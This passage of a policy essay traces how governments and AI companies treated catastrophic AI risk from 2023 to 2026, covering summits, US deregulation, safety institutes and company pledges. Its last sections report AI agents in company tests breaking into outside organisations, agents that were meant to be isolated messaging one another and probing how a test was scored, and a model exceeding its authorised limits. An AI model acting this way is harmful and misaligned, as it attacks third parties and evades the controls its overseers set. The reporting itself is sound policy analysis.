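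Word counts are a crude measure, and the Bletchley text is the longest, though not by enough to explain the difference. The Seoul figures come from the leaders' text in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Ministers who met the next day wrote more bluntly that it was "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", according to a copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The sharpest break therefore came between Seoul and Paris.

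*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how powerful people in AI talk about the technology, finds a shift "from safety to action", with an early sign at Seoul, where governments added innovation to the agenda. However, the countries at Bletchley had already recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, in the text published by the UK government. Governments had wanted the benefits of AI from the start, but by 2025 they had mostly stopped writing about its gravest dangers.

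The turn to competitiveness came partly because more countries took part in the summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) counts 28 participants at both Bletchley and Seoul and more than 90 countries expected in Paris. A country with no advanced AI developer has more reason to ask how it will get access to the technology than how to restrain the companies building it. Business Standard reported that 58 countries endorsed the Paris declaration, while The Week reported 61. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91 countries and organisations for New Delhi. But wider participation can't explain why the American government changed its own position.

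The United States and Britain also had different reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security, so it was partly asking for more attention to danger. The American delegation objected to regulation. China had declined to sign at Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), but it signed in Paris. A year later all three countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which required nothing of them.

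### The American case for competing

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025, three days after cancelling Joe Biden's order on AI. The new order made it US policy to enhance the country's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agencies had to suspend or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim, and officials had 180 days to write an action plan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ideological bias is the only fault in AI systems that the order mentions.

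Vice President JD Vance gave fuller reasons in Paris on 11 February. He began by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and making sure workers benefit.

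Vance compared AI to the steam engine, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of…'*. In remarks quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), he warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It is reasonable to worry about regulating a new technology too early, because legislators can easily regulate the wrong thing, which was also Gavin Newsom's complaint about California's SB 1047. A bad rule is then hard to remove because companies have adapted to it.

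He also suggested that people should be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might protect it from competitors. This applies directly to Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency. Whatever Altman's motives, a licence would have cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a start-up.

The argument about rivals is harder to answer. Vance said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. If such a government would otherwise build the most powerful systems, American restraint might only change who controls them. Partly for this reason, supporters of a pause had asked for an international agreement, but none existed.

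*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that this framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival. Once people accept that survival depends on winning, they will see almost any safety rule as a dangerous delay. Yet a duty to report test results would cause little delay, and a duty to protect model weights from theft would help in a contest with China. Vance opposed "excessive" regulation, but the argument about rivals doesn't establish how much regulation is excessive.

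Vance's speech partly fits the tech panic account. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), which implies that the fear was exaggerated. But he added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", as quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025). Most of his speech was about the drawbacks of caution, which is closer to Downs's third stage. The people weighing those drawbacks were again politicians and companies, and the Republican Party had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order. The change in Washington therefore seems to have come more from a new president with different priorities, as Peters and Hogwood described, than from a discouraged public.

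The election can't explain the change elsewhere. Britain's Labour government published a plan for AI growth a week before Trump took office. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI on the day of Vance's speech.

The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. *Winning the Race* compared AI to the space race and argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations were about removing rules, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. It also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give the state federal money for AI.

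Yet the plan contains more about catastrophic risk than the Paris or New Delhi declarations do. It acknowledges that the inner workings of advanced systems are poorly understood and recommends research on interpreting and controlling them. It also proposes that government experts test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and that orders for synthetic DNA be screened. Biden's order had named some of the same dangers. The main difference is that the new plan treats them as matters for government research, testing and security, and places no general duty on developers to report on their most powerful models.

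### How officials and companies read DeepSeek

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

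The release of DeepSeek's R1 mainly made an existing argument more persuasive, and did not start the turn to competitiveness. Senators had warned about China's progress in May 2024, and Trump signed his order four days before Nvidia's shares fell. Supporters of regulation had been able to reply that China was well behind and that the United States had time to be careful, but that reply was much harder to defend after R1.

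The same event could also be read as a warning that dangerous capabilities might spread faster than governments could respond if a company could build such a capable model cheaply and publish it. Bengio warned that a closer race is usually bad for safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on whether countries have a duty to regulate AI as an existential risk, describes DeepSeek and a new Alibaba model as intensifying the competition and treats this as part of the danger.

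R1 also exposed a weakness in the threshold of 10^26 operations used in Biden's order and SB 1047. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's training compute at a few per cent of that, yet R1 performed nearly as well as the best models. Newsom had warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous as larger ones, though nobody had shown that R1 was. One possible response was to write better rules, based on tests of what a model can do, but more officials and executives in Washington concluded that the country needed to go faster.

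Companies used the same argument when the White House asked for advice on its action plan in March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI as warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws. In May, at a Senate committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Altman said that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous". He had proposed a licence to the Senate two years earlier.

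DeepSeek's release, like ChatGPT's, was a dramatic advance in capability that millions of people could see and use, and both drew enormous attention to AI. But after ChatGPT's success, scientists and the heads of leading labs issued warnings, while most of those who explained DeepSeek to the public were investors and politicians worried about China. This suggests that a new capability can renew attention to AI without renewing attention to its dangers, and that the effect depends heavily on who explains it.

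### The moratorium on state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a company could not compete with China while following fifty sets of rules. This was a serious point, because states were passing more than a hundred AI laws a year, some of which overlapped. If concern about competitiveness had fully replaced concern about harm, Congress should have welcomed the ban.

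The Senate tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On 1 July it voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had tried to negotiate a shorter ban with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists. She then decided the compromise would not protect them and led the effort to remove the ban. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also opposed it.

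Fewer senators opposed the ban than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, those who favoured the ban had little reason to defend it publicly, and even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it. Few of the 99 voted that way because of extinction risk; their stated reasons were mostly children, musicians, consumers and the right of states to make their own laws. The vote is better evidence that harms people could already see still mattered politically, and that the argument about China did not outweigh them.

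In December 2025, Trump continued the push against state AI laws with an executive order. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid them. The order spared state laws on child safety, according to Stanford HAI. By then California had passed a weaker successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

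### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group outside government, again raised the danger that the summits had stopped mentioning. It published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them.

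This request was more demanding than the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and far more specific than the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed again. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, but they did not sign this one, which would have limited their own work.

The new signatories included people much further removed from AI, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Prince Harry. More than 800 people had signed at launch, and the number passed 100,000 within weeks. Signing takes little effort, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how much the issue mattered to those who signed. No government adopted the proposal. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI to speed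 up scientific discovery, which Stanford HAI describes as comparable in ambition to the Manhattan Project.

Still, Downs expected people to grow bored with a problem or suppress thoughts of it, whereas the signatories were paying more attention to AI risk. They also now had allies on the nationalist right, which had produced many of the arguments for racing China.

### Whether official attention fell

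If officials had lost interest in AI itself, they would probably have held fewer hearings and proposed fewer laws. The table gives counts from the 2026 AI Index and from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A dash marks a year for which neither edition includes a total.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
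| AI bills proposed in Congress | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI in 75 countries and territories | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| AI laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US federal regulations on AI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |

Only the number of witnesses has clearly fallen since 2023. It dropped by 22 per cent but was still more than five times the 2022 figure. The House held few hearings during a long government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, which may explain some of the drop. The number of proposed bills almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although only four became law in 2024. Attention to AI as a whole therefore stayed close to its 2023 level or rose above it.

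These totals are much less informative about risk, because a hearing on extinction and a hearing on data centres count the same. For example, the number of federal regulations hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most in 2024, with 14, while the Executive Office of the President issued 28 in 2025. Those 28 regulations include Order 14179, an order to remove rules on AI.

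The choice of witnesses gives a little more evidence of a new frame. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 27 per cent in the 2023–24 Congress to 37 per cent in the first year of the next, while universities' share fell from 25 to 15 per cent. This evidence is indirect, because company witnesses can also talk about danger, as Altman did in 2023. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses by subject, with 113 on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence, but these totals combine the years from 2017 to 2025 and so can't show a shift.

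Studies of testimony at the hearings don't fill the gap. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI oversight, all in 2023 and 2024. The hearings' titles show that the subject was already broad, since one was about journalism and another about deepfakes in elections. *Regulating AI* (2026) finds that states' official policy documents discussed risks, including privacy, misuse and job losses, in far less depth than benefits. A growing number of state laws is therefore not evidence that state officials had taken up the extinction statement's concern.

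On this evidence, official attention shifted to other subjects more than it declined. Catastrophic risk received much less attention in the summit declarations and was no longer central to White House policy, but the action plan still addressed it as a question of national security. Legislators meanwhile spent more of their effort on harm to children, artists and consumers. Downs wrote that parts of a fading problem may become attached to the new dominant problem. Something like this happened to AI risk, except that the new dominant problem was also about AI.

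Because of that exception, attention to AI's dangers could return more quickly. When a war or a recession draws attention away from the environment, the politicians and reporters who followed it move to other work. In 2025 those who had followed AI risk were mostly still following AI, so they would already know the companies and the technology if a serious incident occurred.

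## What became of the institutions and pledges of 2023

Summit declarations had stopped mentioning catastrophe by 2025, but most of the bodies and rules that governments created in 2023 to deal with it still existed. Downs expected such bodies to outlive the public's interest and continue to have some effect. Under the panic-neglect account, they also survive, but without the money to do their work. Their budgets, powers and output are therefore better evidence than their survival for deciding between the two accounts.

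Governments have given some of the institutions and pledges of 2023 more money or wider powers. Peters and Hogwood's classes of maintenance, succession and termination don't cover these cases, so they are counted here as extended.

### Britain's institute and the scientific report

Britain started its AI Safety Institute with £100 million. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The institute continued to study how AI systems might escape human control, and its funding grew, even though the new name suggested that ministers had lost interest in safety. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million.

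The 2025 funding does not fit the panic-neglect account well, because the government committed it in a year without a disaster, when ministers were talking mainly about growth. A further £120 million, announced in October 2026, is easier to explain as a reaction to a scare. By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK, an industry association that had lobbied for the increase, puts the whole package for AI security at more than £415 million in its summary *Budget Bytes*.

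The institute also gained access to developers' models, which most had reportedly not yet given it in April 2024. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing lists of vulnerabilities that the institute had found in their newest systems, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. The institute still has no power to stop a release.

The institute provides the staff for the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio agreed at Bletchley to lead. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report. Governments have kept the project going, but its influence on them is harder to find. Neither the Paris declaration nor the New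 Delhi one mentions the report.

### America's institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute under Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. The institute survived when Donald Trump cancelled the order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

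The renaming counts as succession because the institute's mandate changed too. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the original institute was to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring together people working on responsible development. Lutnick's version was to help companies write voluntary standards, test models for dangers to national security and look for hidden flaws in foreign systems.

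The centre continued testing models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, its parent agency. Developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

But the centre was losing its influence. In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer also reports that the centre played only a minor part when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it had tested the technology days earlier. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had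 no permanent director and a third name, which included Trump's preferred term "Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

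Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, and its annual allocation is still $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's ratio is closer to one-sixth because it also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

This looks like the neglect that the World Bank's working group described, except that Congress never funded the centre generously. Since 2025 the centre has lost independence and authority more than money. It also has supporters. OpenAI has asked for more money for it, and a House bill would establish it in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule prevented them from going above $20 million.

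### From Biden's order to state law

Order 14110 is the clearest case of a measure being ended. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Its main requirement for companies was that they report on their most powerful models. This was especially easy to remove because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. No federal reporting duty replaced it. Some of the order's instructions to the government lasted. In April 2025 the White House rewrote Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but kept the chief AI officers that the order had required.

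The order's definitions reappeared in state law. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both use its threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the New York law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Biden's order had named much the same three dangers.

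Both laws are milder than the vetoed SB 1047 because they rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

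New York has also created institutions. An office in its Department of Financial Services will supervise the largest developers, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems with the help of $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the federal centre's annual allocation.

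Some state AI legislation failed or was weakened. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one that mainly requires notice, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

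The federal government has still not overridden the other states' laws. Neither Trump's December 2025 order nor a Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state rules as already pre-empted was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November 2026 its Democratic co-author proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

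### European enforcement and delay

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

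The Commission used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result.

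Campaigners wanted more than requests for information, which demand little of developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission has reasons to be careful, since Trump had already threatened to retaliate over a European fine on Google.

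Meanwhile, a package of amendments known as the Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The high-risk rules date from the Commission's 2021 draft, before ChatGPT, while negotiators settled the duties on general-purpose models during the surge of attention in 2023. Those duties went ahead on time, although they deal with a newer and more speculative danger than the discrimination and everyday safety problems that the high-risk rules cover. If governments had simply neglected AI risk after the surge, we would expect them to have delayed the duties on general-purpose models instead.

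### What companies had promised

The companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 never formally withdrew them, and legislators have since made some of those commitments legal requirements. EU law now requires AI-generated content to be marked, and US state laws require public reports on powerful models. Testing by the US government is still voluntary, under agreements that CAISI renegotiated. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

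Companies' own policies were easier to change. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It was one of the few promises that year that could have forced a company to stop training or deploying a model.

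Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy requires regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not accept similar limits.

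A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may barely reduce the danger and gives up its influence to competitors who may be less careful. JD Vance had made a similar argument about China a year earlier. But any developer that is not clearly ahead can use this argument, so if all of them accept it, none will stop.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, were similarly divided in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They welcomed the risk reports, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic discloses about itself. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. This is fair, but the old promise at least gave outsiders a clear standard to hold Anthropic to. By July 2026 the policy was at version 3.4, which still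 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic decided that acting alone on the danger would require too great a sacrifice, not that the danger was exaggerated, as the tech panic account would suggest. This is closer to Downs's third stage.

### How many survived

The table classifies eight products of the 2023 surge. It includes the summit series but leaves out the EU's high-risk rules, which are older, and the state laws, which came later.

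| Product of 2023 | Position by December 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | New name, narrower remit, much more money | Extended |
| US AI Safety Institute | New mandate, about $10 million a year, no permanent director | Succeeded |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked, with no federal reporting duty in its place | Terminated |
| International AI Safety Report | Second full edition published in February 2026 | Maintained |
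| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force, with fines available since August 2026 | Maintained |
| AI safety summits | Later summits on action and impact | Succeeded |
| White House voluntary commitments | Partly replaced by laws and newer agreements | Succeeded |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Replaced by a promise that depends on competitors | Terminated |

Of the eight institutions and pledges from 2023, one was extended, two were maintained, three were replaced by successors and two were terminated. Six of the eight survived in some form, as Downs would expect. Succession was the most common outcome, as it was in Peters and Hogwood's much larger record. Only the American institute comes close to the body starved of resources that the panic-neglect account predicts.

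The count depends on several judgements. Anthropic still has a scaling policy, so counting the policy instead of the promise would move that case from terminated to succeeded. The EU's duties could count as extended because the Commission can now enforce them, although the law had set the enforcement date in advance. With only eight cases, a few such changes would alter which class is largest.

The count also gives equal weight to a law covering 27 countries and one company's promise. Both terminations removed a direct constraint on developers, while several of the institutions and pledges that remain only involve study, testing or discussion. The state laws have since restored a duty to report, but nothing has brought back a commitment to stop. The count can't show whether any of these bodies made AI safer, since a well-funded institute can find a dangerous flaw and still have no power to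 keep the model off the market.

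## The return of AI risk to politics in 2026

In January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei complained that opinion about AI had swung from exaggerated "doomerism" in 2023 and 2024 to talk of opportunity that ignored the threats. In an essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. Within months, governments were again treating AI as dangerous, initially because of one model's capabilities and later because of the actions of other models.

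### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought could reshape cybersecurity. It also formed a group with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others to secure the world's most critical software.

The same day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington, so the meeting was somewhat less dramatic than it sounds. A year earlier, JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett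 was now defending the warning on Fox News.

Within a week, Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one test, models tried to take over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A newer version later completed all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New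 Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Some people still thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but banks would still have reason to worry if a second model had similar abilities.

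In 2023, governments had to rely largely on developers and outside experts for information about the dangers of AI. By 2026, the institute that Britain set up around the time of the Bletchley summit could check a company's claim within days. The institute was a product of the first surge of attention to AI risk, and it made the second surge more credible.

### Agents that attacked outside companies

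In July, an OpenAI cybersecurity test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, led to an attack on a real company. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

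On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Neither company had asked its models to attack these targets.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. He was worried about what a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies might do, and thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is very uncertain, but he could point to something that had already happened on a smaller scale.

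People disagreed about whether the incidents revealed uncontrollable technology or careless companies. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto calls the distinction irrelevant because people had felt the danger either way. He is right about public attention, but the distinction matters for policy. Ordinary security rules and inspections could prevent most repetitions if the cause was carelessness, but better security only contains the problem if the models also pursue goals that nobody gave them.

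### Calls for a slower pace

In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked on the systems themselves, so critics could not easily dismiss them as outsiders.

The companies then paused or shelved some of their own work. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halited external cyber tests and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

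These were the sacrifices developers had avoided in 2023, but they were much smaller than the six-month halt the pause letter had asked for, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic paused some of its training only six months after dropping its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, asked the whole industry to slow down. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he gave as a reason that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, as companies used AI to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps:

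- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's, to check that it was following its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

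Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that training would not stop, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

He also argued that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world, so he thought studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for institutions. An inspectorate or an incident-reporting system takes years to build and would have been useful in 2026 even if researchers could learn little from the 2023 models.

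Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay, according to Alberto. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised to admit evaluators too. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations Security Council.

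Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That accusation had some basis, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China could buy. A Chinese official could easily read the two proposals together as a request for China to slow down while the United States kept its lead.

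### Congress, the summit with Xi and the accord

In early September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control. Cruz's involvement was a notable change because he had been the main Senate sponsor of the ban on state AI laws in 2025.

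The talks did not produce a law before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that by 16 September the chance to act before the vote had essentially gone.

Diplomacy moved faster, and American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade talks when Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 24 September. Trump wrote that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, while Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). The two governments then set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel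 to communicate about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

Trump could agree to a channel for reporting accidents while still refusing to slow AI development, because the channel does not require either country to slow down. For the same reason, it does little about the competition that Amodei wanted to moderate.

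On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team would check that these controls worked, an independent auditor or evaluator would assess them, and a board committee would receive the reports.

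The accord goes further than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which were mainly about testing models before release. It covers training, during which some of the summer's incidents happened, and makes directors responsible for correcting problems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. It is also voluntary, although the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn its steps into law.

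### After the election

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Politicians and the companies kept working on AI risk in the weeks after the election, which suggests that it was more than a campaign issue.

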